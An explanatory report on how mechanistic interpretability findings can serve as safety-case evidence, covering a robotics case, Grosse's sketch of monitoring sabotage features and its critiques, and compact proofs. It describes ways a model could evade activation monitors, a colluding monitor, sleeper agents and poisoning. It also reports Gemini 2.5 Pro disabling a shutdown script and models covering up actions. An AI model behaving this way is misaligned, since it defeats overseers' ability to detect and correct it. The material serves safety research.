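# Using mechanistic interpretability findings as evidence about system-level hazards

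## Safety cases, hazards and what interpretability can find

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which patterns of numbers inside an AI model stand for which concepts, and how the model's parts turn an input into an output. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that developers choose how a model learns but not what it learns. A developer can therefore have every number in a model and still not know why it gave a particular answer.

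A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan's *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety have since adopted them. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable AI models write them too, for their own decisions and for regulators.

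A finding about a model's internals is far from an argument about a whole system, and people now have to connect the two in practice. By December 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had shifted its interpretability team from trying to fully explain neural networks to present-day safety work (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). How much such work can show about the safety of a deployed system depends on the steps between the finding and the argument.

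### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case begins with a claim about the system, for instance that a coding agent (an AI model that writes and edits software with little supervision) will not cause a serious injury in the factories that run its code. Nobody can test a claim that large, so the people who write the case divide it into smaller claims and explain why these together establish the larger one. The smallest claims are narrow enough to check directly against evidence such as a test result, an inspection record or a measurement.

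Safety cases can easily omit the reasoning that connects evidence to claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework that offers evidence but no argument for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack. Without that argument, a reader cannot tell whether the tests covered the attacks that matter.

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would make a claim false or its evidence worthless. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains a draft safety case for an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which wants a coding agent to write software for robots that share a workspace with people. One claim in the draft is that several automated tools, each with a different way of finding faults, check the agent's code before it enters the product. The defeater is that the tools might all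 miss the same faults, in which case the whole set would catch no more than one of them would. Measuring how much the tools' misses overlap would address this defeater. Barrett and colleagues had no such measurement, so the defeater remains in the draft, marking where evidence is missing.

Anthropic chose a weaker term than "safety case" for its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman of Anthropic explains that the company did so because the field has not reached the rigour people expect of a safety case.

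### Hazards belong to systems

Harm is injury or loss. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm under some conditions. For example, a robot whose collision stop fails on certain sensor readings is in a hazardous state even if nobody has yet stepped in front of it. A risk pathway is a described sequence of events from an action of the model to a serious harm, or to a state that makes one likely. Feakins and colleagues use a broader definition from general engineering, which counts any potential source of harm as a hazard. A deceptive tendency in a model would qualify under that definition, but under the narrower one it is a possible cause of a hazard, and someone still has to show how it produces one.

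In established practice, analysts start by listing hazards, using methods such as STPA, which *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies to AI. Feakins and colleagues complain that writers on AI safety cases tend to start instead with what a finished model can do at release, and pay much less attention to earlier design decisions and to what happens to the system afterwards.

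*On the Meaning of AI Safety* observes that when people are asked whether an AI is safe, they commonly answer that it depends on where and how someone uses it. That answer is vague, but it mattered in a case that Barrett and colleagues examined. Google DeepMind had published an argument that scheming by its models (the covert pursuit of aims their users did not intend) could not lead to severe harm inside Google. Barrett and colleagues concluded that RobotCorp could not reuse this argument, partly because it relied on Google's own oversight, which a customer does not get with the model.

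They therefore drew the boundary of RobotCorp's system around the model as the company configured it, the software through which it acts, its permissions, the checks on its code and the robots' physical protections. In their words, the company "assures the configured instance, and not the model". If the company moves to a new model version or widens the agent's permissions, the agent may not add code to the product until the company repeats the checks.

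### The tools

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations change with the input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training. Most interpretability work consists of reading patterns in the activations or altering them.

A feature is a direction in a model's activations that researchers take to represent one concept. The further the activations point in that direction, the more active the feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images, and others that respond to deception, power-seeking or security flaws in code. Researchers label a feature after finding it, based on the texts that activate it most. They then check whether the concept is reliably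 present when the feature is active, and whether changing the feature changes the model's output as they would expect from the label.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds features without anyone telling it which concepts to look for. It takes in the model's activations, x, and has to rebuild them as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f (zero or positive) is how active that feature is on the current token, and b is a fixed offset. Training penalises both the error in the rebuilt activations and the total activity of the features. The second penalty pushes most of the f's to zero. Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries, of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and they explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving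 up to 35 per cent unexplained.

A circuit is a set of connected model parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. In the work Anthropic (2025) describes, researchers first identify features, then trace how the features interact to produce an output. A feature indicates that a concept is present, while a circuit gives an account of how the model got from input to output, which researchers can test by disabling parts of the circuit.

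A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from a model's activations. They train it on examples with known answers, such as statements they have marked as honest or dishonest, and the probe learns whatever pattern separates the two. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers found that activations contain many kinds of information, including sentence length and grammatical categories. Barez and colleagues urge care in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information, because a model may carry information that has no effect on what it does.

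Steering means adding or removing a direction in a model's activations while it runs to see how its behaviour changes. This is an experiment, so it can provide causal evidence, whereas a probe only shows a correlation. Templeton and colleagues manipulated features for deception, power-seeking, flattery and bias and found that each causally influenced the model's outputs.

### Features or neurons

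Researchers do not agree on the right unit of description. Much of the field gave up on the obvious candidate, the neuron (a single computing unit of the network), because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) cites a neuron in an image model that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation, superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to separate those concepts.

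During 2026 several groups returned to using neurons as the basic unit for analysing models. In January Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model as autoencoder features are, and traced circuits through neurons. In October Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition. Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. A technical companion published in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), describes neurons as sparse, predictable and possible to describe briefly.

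Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for a question about a password-cracking program and for a question about the Gospels. Although the topics are unrelated, the neuron contributes the same word, "John", to both answers, for the program John the Ripper and for the evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

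*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata published five days later, tested 23 open models to see how many neurons each must keep on every token for its predictions to stay almost unchanged. The share falls as models grow, from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent in the Gemma 3 family, but the number of neurons rises. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest.

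How much this dispute matters to a safety case depends on the claim being made. An investigator who wants to know what one neuron did in one incident benefits immediately from readable neurons. Someone claiming that nothing dangerous is happening anywhere in the model has to account for every active neuron, and larger models have more of them. Even a perfect description of the model, in whichever unit, would leave out the rest of the system.

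### From an active feature to an injured worker

Suppose RobotCorp's coding agent is writing the routine that halts a robot arm when a person comes too close. An engineer with access to the agent's activations notices that a feature labelled "deception" is strongly active. The scenario and the controls described below come from Barrett and colleagues, but the feature is added here. Four levels separate the engineer's observation from an injury.

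| Level | Meaning | In the robotics story |
|---|---|---|
| Internal finding | A result about the model's activations or circuits | The "deception" feature is active |
| Model behaviour | What the model writes or does | The agent writes a collision stop with a concealed fault |
| Hazardous system state | A state of the whole system that can lead to harm | A robot with that fault works near people |
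| Harm | Injury or loss | The arm strikes a worker |

An argument from internals to harm has to cross the three steps between them, and each step has its own conditions.

The finding is evidence of a fault in the agent's code only if the feature's label is right in this setting, the feature influences the code the agent writes, and that influence causes a fault. The label may be wrong here, because code for a collision stop has to handle false sensor readings and the feature may be responding to that subject matter. Templeton and colleagues found that a single feature can respond both to an instance of a thing and to discussion of it. In their example, the same feature responded to code with a security flaw and to an essay on security flaws. They warn against reading too much into the existence of such features, since knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different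 things. Even a correct label would not establish a fault, because an agent that works out how false readings could mislead the robot may be doing what any careful programmer would do.

Whether the agent's behaviour leads to a hazard depends on what RobotCorp does with the code. In the draft safety case, the company blocks any code that does not correspond to an approved requirement or change request. It runs its automated tools where the agent cannot alter them, and it examines the agent's contributions together in case a fault is spread across several. Two people review each safety-relevant change, first reading it without the agent's explanation. To create a hazard, the concealed fault has to get past all these checks and then run on a robot in service, and the activations don't show whether it will. The same feature, active to the same degree, indicates a much greater risk at a company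 that accepts the agent's code without reading it.

For the hazard to cause harm, a worker must be within reach of the arm when the sensors give the readings on which the stop fails. The physical protections must also fail. Barrett and colleagues give the robot hard limits that software cannot override and a safety monitor that does not depend on the agent's code. If those work, nobody gets hurt, even though the fault remains in the robot.

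The robot can also strike a worker even if the deception feature never activates. The agent may have made an honest mistake in the same routine, which would make the robot behave the same way as a deceptive error would, or it may have correctly implemented an approved requirement that was wrong.

### One open path, or every path closed

An investigator can show that a hazard exists by finding one working path to harm, but excluding the hazard requires closing every path. A finding about a model's internals therefore bears very differently on the two claims.

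Suppose the engineer checks the code because the feature is active, finds a condition under which the arm does not stop, and reproduces the failure on a test robot with the physical limits in place. She has shown the hazard with that test, so it no longer matters much whether "deception" was the right label for the feature, or even whether the feature had anything to do with the fault.

Suppose instead that the feature stays inactive. That would rule out deliberate faults only if the feature activated for every form of deception the agent is capable of, including forms absent from the texts researchers used to label it. The part of the activations that the dictionary leaves out would also have to contain nothing relevant. For Templeton and colleagues, that part was as much as 35 per cent of the variance, and they call their own set of features incomplete. Even if both conditions held, the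 agent could still make honest mistakes, follow wrong requirements or cause harm through the company's other computer systems.

Google DeepMind's argument about scheming met the same difficulty, although it did not use interpretability. Google DeepMind argued that a model needs both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm by scheming, and offered tests as evidence that the model lacked them. Barrett and colleagues object that the argument never showed that all risk pathways require both. An agent might act faster than its overseers can respond, or try one configuration after another until something works, without understanding its surroundings. If even one such pathway exists, showing that the model lacks stealth and situational awareness does not rule out severe harm, no matter how good the tests are.

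Engineers need not list every path to a hazard to block them all, because paths that differ inside the model may pass through the same safeguard outside it. A hard limit on how the arm can move stops deceptive code, mistaken code and code that follows a bad requirement, whatever the model's activations were. This is why engineers put so much effort into such common points. The safety argument then depends on these safeguards. Barrett and colleagues record as an open defeater that their code checks suffice only if no single failure can disable more than one of them. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also warns that ordinary variation in day-to-day operation can gradually erode the calibration and independence of safeguards.

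### Evidence, check or safeguard

An internal finding can enter a safety case in three roles, and what it has to prove depends on which.

An interpretability finding can serve as direct evidence for a claim. RobotCorp might claim that its agent does not plant faults, and cite the fact that the deception feature stayed inactive over a large body of work. This is the most demanding use, because the inference from the feature's activity to the agent's behaviour then has to hold for all the code the agent might write. It is much easier to use the same feature to support a claim that the agent planted a fault on a particular day, since the engineer can examine the code from that day.

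Interpretability findings can also serve as a check on other evidence. Most evidence about AI models is black-box evidence, which comes from inputs and outputs, including the model's written reasoning. One defeater in the RobotCorp case is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. The outputs look the same whether the good behaviour is genuine or only for the test. White-box evidence, which comes from the model's internals, may reveal that the model recognised the test. The company would then trust the test result less, though the finding alone would not establish whether the agent is safe. The need for such checks is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so there is less to catch by reading that reasoning.

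Finally, RobotCorp could build the feature into a safeguard that holds back code for an engineer to review whenever the feature is strongly active. The safety case must then treat the feature as a component of the system, much as *Safety Cases* (2024) treats an agent and the classifier that monitors its outputs as a single subsystem. The company needs to know how many bad changes the monitor catches, how many good ones it delays, and whether anyone acts on the alarm in time. It can measure these without settling what the feature means. A readable feature may still make a poor alarm. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), single neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

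The roles do not substitute for one another. A monitor that catches most bad changes may be well worth installing, but a lack of alerts is weak evidence that the agent writes no bad changes, because the monitor also raises no alert for the ones it misses.

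## A proposed safety case based on monitoring dangerous features

In November 2024 Roger Grosse, a researcher at Anthropic, sketched a safety case that depends on interpretability. It assumes that a model cannot commit serious sabotage without activating certain features. If so, a developer who monitors those features and finds them inactive has good reason to think that the model is not sabotaging anything. Grosse was trying to rule out a hazard, which is the hardest thing to do with evidence from a model's internals.

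Grosse's sketch is one of three in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, which Anthropic published as hypothetical examples, not as policy. ASL-4 is the risk level in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting on their own. The other two sketches rely on AI control (safeguards designed to hold even if the model works against them) and on an analysis of the model's incentives. *Anthropic Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, a forum post that introduced the sketches to other safety researchers, explains that they are needed because the simplest reason to believe a model will not cause a catastrophe is that it isn't capable of one, and developers lose that reason as their models improve. Grosse wrote that none of the three sketches "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

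### The argument in order

Grosse sorts dangerous features into two grades. High-concern features represent things that a safe model should almost never compute in ordinary use, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan. Medium-concern features, such as deception, are a problem only in some contexts.

1. The developer trains a dictionary of features on the model's activations and searches it for dangerous ones. One way to search is to have another model read the texts that activate each feature and propose a label. Another is to instruct the model to misbehave, or disturb its activations until it does, and see which features become active.
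2. The developer monitors the dangerous features whenever anyone uses the model, inside the company or outside. An alert leads to a detailed analysis of the session. If features of high concern activate more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.
3. The developer tests the method on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a known fault. If disabling a feature stops a model organism from misbehaving, the developer concludes that the feature causes the misbehaviour.
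4. A red team tries to build a model organism that can misbehave in some specific context without setting off the tests.
5. The developer never trains the model against the monitor, so the model gets no signal from which it could learn to hide.

Grosse concludes from this that the model will be unable to sabotage the organisation or undermine its oversight without triggering the monitor and a detailed analysis of the session.

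If this conclusion held, the developer would have a chance to catch any harm that begins with deliberate sabotage, regardless of the model's permissions or the software around it. Most criticism of the sketch concerns whether steps 1 to 5 can support a word as strong as "unable".

### Finding a feature that almost never activates

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find a feature of high concern. The withdrawal rule makes this difficult. Suppose people use a model for a billion sessions and "a handful" means five. A feature that activates by mistake in one session out of ten million would activate about a hundred times, and the company would have to withdraw a harmless model. A usable feature can therefore activate in only about five harmless sessions in a billion. A sparse autoencoder generally learns only features that occur in its training data,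 and researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it. If a feature activates rarely enough to satisfy the rule, ordinary use of the model provides almost no data from which to learn or label it.

The data would have to come from somewhere else. Goldowsky-Dill listed several possible sources, all with drawbacks.

The developer could learn the features on an earlier version of the model, before safety training, and hope that they carry over to the finished model. Or it could run the finished model over transcripts of harmful behaviour that the model did not produce, and record the activations. But a model reading about sabotage is not committing it, and a feature can respond to both, as Templeton and colleagues found with security flaws.

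Telling the model to behave badly is probably not enough, because a model fit for release should refuse to take catastrophic actions even when instructed to. The developer could instead perturb the model's activations until it misbehaves. Researchers have used this method to uncover hidden behaviour in "sleeper agents", model organisms that act normally until a trigger appears. But it is unclear how to learn features from a perturbed model and apply them to the unperturbed one.

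Features of medium concern are easier because harmless examples exist. A model may lie while playing a shady car salesman, or in the party game Mafia, which involves lying. If researchers learn a deception feature from such cases, it might also activate when the model assures a programmer that code with a backdoor is safe. Goldowsky-Dill wanted experiments to confirm this. He thought researchers could probably gather enough evidence to believe that features transfer from these artificial settings to real use, but would find it hard to become highly confident.

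Later evidence gives some support to this caution. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, reports that a classifier built from a few readable autoencoder features generally did not handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, although the team had expected it to. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, describe an older example involving BERT, an early language model. Researchers collected the sentences that most strongly activated one of its neurons and saw a convincing pattern. When they repeated the search on a different dataset, the neuron responded most strongly to a different kind of sentence. A developer who labels a "harmful plan" feature from staged misbehaviour could make the same mistake, and would have few real cases to check the label against.

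Goldowsky-Dill also suggested working through specific catastrophes to see which feature would reveal each one. In one of his examples, a scheming model inserts a backdoor into the code of the server that runs it. In another, a model trained on poisoned data misbehaves when it encounters a particular trigger. In a third, a model assigned to monitor another colludes with it and does not flag an unsafe action. It is far from obvious that one feature would reveal all of these. The colluding monitor only has to give one wrong answer, and may not need to represent a harmful plan to do so. The poisoned model may simply have learned to respond to its trigger.

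Grosse agreed that finding these features is an open problem and may not be solvable. He replied that perhaps no single feature indicates bad intent well enough, but a circuit or a rule combining several features would. His example was a rule that raises an alert if a feature for intending a harmful plan is active and features that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not. He said the logic of the safety case would stay much the same.

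A rule like this should cause fewer false alarms, since a model writing a thriller would no longer trigger it. But a model that carries out a harmful plan while playing a character could have both kinds of feature active, and the monitor would not flag it. Whenever developers add an exception to reduce false alarms, they need to test whether it could let sabotage through.

### Whether sabotage needs the feature

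Even a correctly labelled feature supports Grosse's conclusion only if sabotage is impossible without it. His evidence for this comes from disabling features in model organisms. If a model organism stops sabotaging when researchers switch a feature off, that model needed that feature in that setting. The deployed model might instead use a combination of features that nobody has identified, a feature missing from the dictionary, or some mechanism that features describe badly. Critics raised these possibilities soon after Grosse published the sketch. They also expected the evidence to weaken over time, since more capable models will presumably find more ways to sabotage.

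Google DeepMind's team encountered two problems that make this worse. Autoencoders fail to reconstruct part of the activations, and this error shows no sign of going away. Also, when researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often make up for the loss, which makes the results of such experiments hard to interpret. A feature that drives sabotage might look unimportant because other parts took over when researchers switched it off, and the developer could then leave it out of the monitor.

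The number of model organisms also limits what the tests can show. A monitor that misses one saboteur in seven would still catch 20 out of 20 about one time in twenty, so a perfect score does not rule out a miss rate that high. This calculation also assumes that the 20 resemble the saboteurs the developer will eventually face, which is doubtful, because researchers build the kinds they know how to build. Goldowsky-Dill thought that model organisms of data poisoning were feasible but that realistic models of scheming would be difficult. He also mentioned catching the first model that really schemes and studying that, but called it a risky game. Grosse took no position on where the model organisms should come from.

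One reader of the sketch was more favourable. If researchers found a feature that was necessary for misbehaviour in every member of a varied and realistic set of model organisms, and found it without much searching through those same cases, the reader would be at least 80 per cent confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt by a scheming model. The limit on searching matters because, with millions of features to choose from, some will fit a small set of cases by chance. If the company could also prove what the model had done and shut it down, the risk would fall to a fifth or less of what it was. The reader doubted that researchers would find such a feature and worried that it might raise too many false alarms.

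A monitor with an 80 per cent chance of detecting sabotage would be very good, but that rate falls well short of showing that a model is unable to commit sabotage undetected. The developer also can't count on catching the model over repeated attempts. If each attempt independently had a 20 per cent chance of escaping notice, three attempts would all escape less than 1 per cent of the time. But if the monitor misses the first attempt because the model works through an unidentified feature, it will probably miss the next two for the same reason.

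A model might also learn to avoid the monitor. Grosse considered it implausible that a model could work out how to manipulate its own activations without any training signal from the monitor, though he noted that a real safety case would have to justify this. Another commenter proposed an easy test, which is to ask Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible. Repeating the test on models of different sizes would show whether the ability grows with scale. If a model succeeded, that would seriously weaken step 5, though failure would not prove that a model could never hide a plan. Model organisms might also cheat indirectly, by deliberately routing all their misbehaviour through one feature during the tests so that the developer trusts the wrong monitor. That seems hard to do, but someone would still have to check.

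Steps 2 to 4 don't require the monitor to use a readable feature. Any classifier could take its place if it gave high scores when model organisms misbehaved and low scores otherwise. But understanding a readable feature might give the developer a reason to expect the monitor to work on kinds of misbehaviour that no one has tested. Results so far are discouraging. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that sparse autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. Harmful intent is also much easier to detect in users' messages than in a model, because researchers can collect as many examples of such messages as they like.

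### Whether a company would withdraw the model

Suppose a feature of high concern activates six times, and engineers read all six sessions and find nothing wrong. Under Grosse's rule, the company must still withdraw its best model and offer customers a weaker one.

Getting decision-makers to act on this monitoring would probably be difficult. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioural to persuade them. A board of directors can understand what happened if a model copies itself to an outside server, but when a direction in the model's activations exceeds a threshold, the board has to trust the dictionary, the label and the tests on model organisms, each of which can reasonably be doubted. Interpretability researchers have already published these doubts, so an executive who wants to keep selling the model could cite them.

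*AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* argues that companies are unlikely to produce such safety cases for existentially dangerous AI, and that they will proceed without them. A company that would release a model without a convincing argument that it is safe probably won't withdraw one because of an ambiguous alert.

There is also a decent chance that the executive would be right. Google DeepMind describes an investigation in which researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems to solve on a computer and told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. This looks like grounds for withdrawing a model, but after reading its written reasoning, the team formed a simpler hypothesis, that the model was confused because it could not both finish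 the problems and let the computer shut down. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, the model complied every time.

The team did not use the model's activations. They had believed that white-box methods were inherently more rigorous than black-box ones, but concluded that they are not and that both can mislead. They also advise against validating an interpretability result only by interpretability's own standards. In their view, a change in the model's behaviour when researchers steer it is stronger evidence than finding that a feature has some causal effect and appears to represent a concept. Their position is close to Greenblatt's, though they wanted to avoid fooling themselves and Greenblatt wanted to convince others.

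This objection doesn't apply to all of Grosse's sketch. Detailed analysis of a session can turn an internal alert into behavioural evidence, much as RobotCorp's engineer did by reproducing the arm's failure on a test robot. This is harder when the harm is too subtle for the engineers to recognise, such as a backdoor that looks like an ordinary bug. The company may then have to decide based on the activations alone.

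Agreeing on a rule before release could help a little, because the company has less to lose then by accepting a strict threshold. The rule could specify what "a handful" means, who counts the alerts and whether anyone may overrule the result. The company would still need confidence that the feature indicates danger. Otherwise it would be committing to withdraw models whether or not they were dangerous.

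### Disagreement about what interpretability can deliver

Whether the sketch could become a real safety case depends on how far interpretability can advance. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of a "tantalizing possibility" that researchers could understand the inner workings of AI before models become overwhelmingly powerful. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Amodei was optimistic about having an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Grosse's argument needs something like this, because with a scan that reliably detected any harmful plan, the developer would no longer have to guess which features to watch.

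Hendrycks and Hiscott think the whole approach is misguided. They compare a large AI model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing individual molecules. They doubt that anyone can reduce the terabytes of weights in an advanced model to an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If it were possible, they suggest, the model would not have needed to be so large. They also cite the field's record, including a popular technique that highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's decision. Its output barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. In 2023 DeepMind spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed one task. The neurons it identified did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so they were at best part of the explanation.

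The argument about size does not fully apply to Grosse's sketch, because a monitor for harmful plans needs a complete list of dangerous mechanisms, which might be short even if a complete description of the model would be very long. The point about exceptions is more damaging. Any summary of a model that is simple enough to understand will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones, such as sabotage by a model that behaves well nearly all the time.

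Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent", which is no longer fair now that Anthropic runs monitors based on interpretability tools. They still want researchers to study a model's internals, but they prefer representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses them. A developer could build Grosse's monitor that way, but would still have to show that the monitor would catch all sabotage.

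Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, holds a position between these two. He argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI but is worth having as one layer of defence among several. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said that the most ambitious version of the field's original vision was probably dead, and that he did not see "a realistic world" in which researchers understand enough of a model's complexities to give the robust guarantees that some people want.

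On Nanda's view, a safety case could keep Grosse's monitor but would have to give up his conclusion that the model cannot cause harm unnoticed. It would instead have to state how much risk remains. A monitor that misses some sabotage can still reduce the risk, provided it catches things other safeguards miss. Monitoring activations is attractive for this reason, because a model that has learned to write innocent-looking reasoning has not necessarily learned to have innocent-looking activations.

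### Two teams change direction

Anthropic did not have a finished argument of Grosse's kind to use when it assessed sabotage risk in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible.

A month later, Google DeepMind's team announced its own change. It had given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks and would work on what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team was disappointed by the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own. It also found that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour that now matters most, which occurs in large models that reason at length and act as agents in complicated environments. A model capable of the sabotage Grosse had in mind would have all these characteristics.

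The team was particularly critical of how it had spent 2024, much of which went into sparse autoencoders. It had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could rebuild a model's activations using few features. Perfect accuracy would be very useful but is unrealistic, and although the numbers improved, the team could not say what a smaller error allowed anyone to do that a larger one had not. Grosse's sketch has the same problem, because there is no known way to convert a dictionary's reconstruction error into the probability that it has missed a dangerous feature.

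The team now wants researchers to test their methods on tasks with a clear result, such as finding a hidden goal that other researchers have given a model. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) also cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. The team still considers sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, but for a known target it recommends putting together a dataset and studying it directly. This advice is hard to follow for anyone who wants to detect harmful plans in a well-behaved model, because they don't have such a dataset.

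Google DeepMind describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and does not say that it is useless or should stop. Some people thought the team was giving up too much. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. This is a good argument for continuing to fund basic research, but it does not help a company decide this year whether a model is safe to release, because a safety case can only use understanding that already exists.

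Anthropic's interpretability team followed with its own shift in December 2026. Lindsey writes that it now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models have done things investigators want to explain, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Interpretability is a natural way to find out what a model was "thinking" at the time. Another reason is that Claude's written reasoning has become a less reliable guide. OpenAI has reported a similar problem, with GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

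Anthropic now monitors model activations in production for signs of trouble. But Lindsey's team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, which is the role Grosse's sketch would have given them.

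## Proving limits on a small model's errors from its circuit

Tests on model organisms could not show that a deployed model is unable to commit sabotage unnoticed. A mathematical proof could, in principle, support a claim that strong. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced a way to derive such proofs from a model's circuit, and tried it on a very small model with a harmless task. (Jason Gross, who led the project, is not the Roger Grosse who sketched the monitoring safety case.)

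The model reads K whole numbers between 0 and 63 and must output the largest. It is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, with only one layer and one attention head (the component that moves information between tokens). The team trained 151 such models on sequences of four numbers. On average, the models gave the correct answer for 99.92 per cent of all possible sequences.

### Checking every input

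The simplest proof is to run the model on every sequence and count the correct answers. With a vocabulary of 64 and K = 4, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. Gross said in an AXRP podcast interview, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), that this takes about a minute. The result is exact and requires no understanding of the model.

Each extra number multiplies the work by at least 64. For K = 20 there are about 10³⁶ sequences, and checking them all would take roughly 10²¹ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

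A shorter proof has two parts. One is a computation, C, that takes a model's weights and returns a percentage. The other is a general argument that C never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights:

C(M) ≤ accuracy(M), for every model M with this architecture

Running C on a particular model then gives a guaranteed minimum for that model. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the arithmetic needed to run C, not counting the time they spend studying the model beforehand.

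### Splitting the model into parts

The attention head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention relative to the other numbers by about 3.4. Given 17, 52, 40, 9, the head attends to 52 nearly three million times as strongly as to 40. The margin is much smaller for 51, 51, 52, 51, because the three 51s together get almost as much attention as the 52. The order of the numbers has little effect, and so does a direct path that carries the last number to the output and bypasses the head.

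The team's "cubic" proof relies on the output being a weighted mixture. Suppose the model answers 52 on every sequence that ends in 9 and otherwise contains only 52s and 17s, and that the same holds with 40s in place of the 17s. Gross and colleagues prove that it must then answer 52 on the earlier example, 17, 52, 40, 9, because a mixture of 17 and 40 can't interfere with the right answer more than the worse of the two does alone. C therefore has to check only combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are at most 64³, or 262,144, of these, however long the sequence is. For each combination, the proof assumes the least favourable order.

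"Sub-cubic" proofs reduce computation further by making more worst-case assumptions. They treat all numbers well below the largest as a single case. They also use the worst values for the head and the direct path separately, even if no real sequence produces both. If the second-largest number is too close to the largest, they count the model as wrong.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy guaranteed |
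|---|---|---|
| Every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The reduction in computation matters most where brute force is impossible. For K = 20, the cubic proof guaranteed 88.4 per cent accuracy on average and ran in under two minutes.

### Understanding, length and tightness

Gross and colleagues ran 102 proof strategies on each of the 151 models. They measured how much understanding each strategy used by counting the values that the explanation did not supply and that had to be looked up in the model. Checking every input left about a billion such values, while the cubic proof left about 16,000. In general, proofs that used more understanding were shorter.

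Proofs that relied more on an understanding of the model guaranteed less, because every simplification ignores something the real model does, and the proof has to allow for the worst case in whatever it ignores. But among proofs of the same kind and length, more accurate explanations gave tighter bounds. For example, one simplification treats attention as depending only on the size of each number, and the guarantee was higher for models in which this was closer to the truth. The trend was loose, accounting for only 41 per cent of the variation even where it was clearest.

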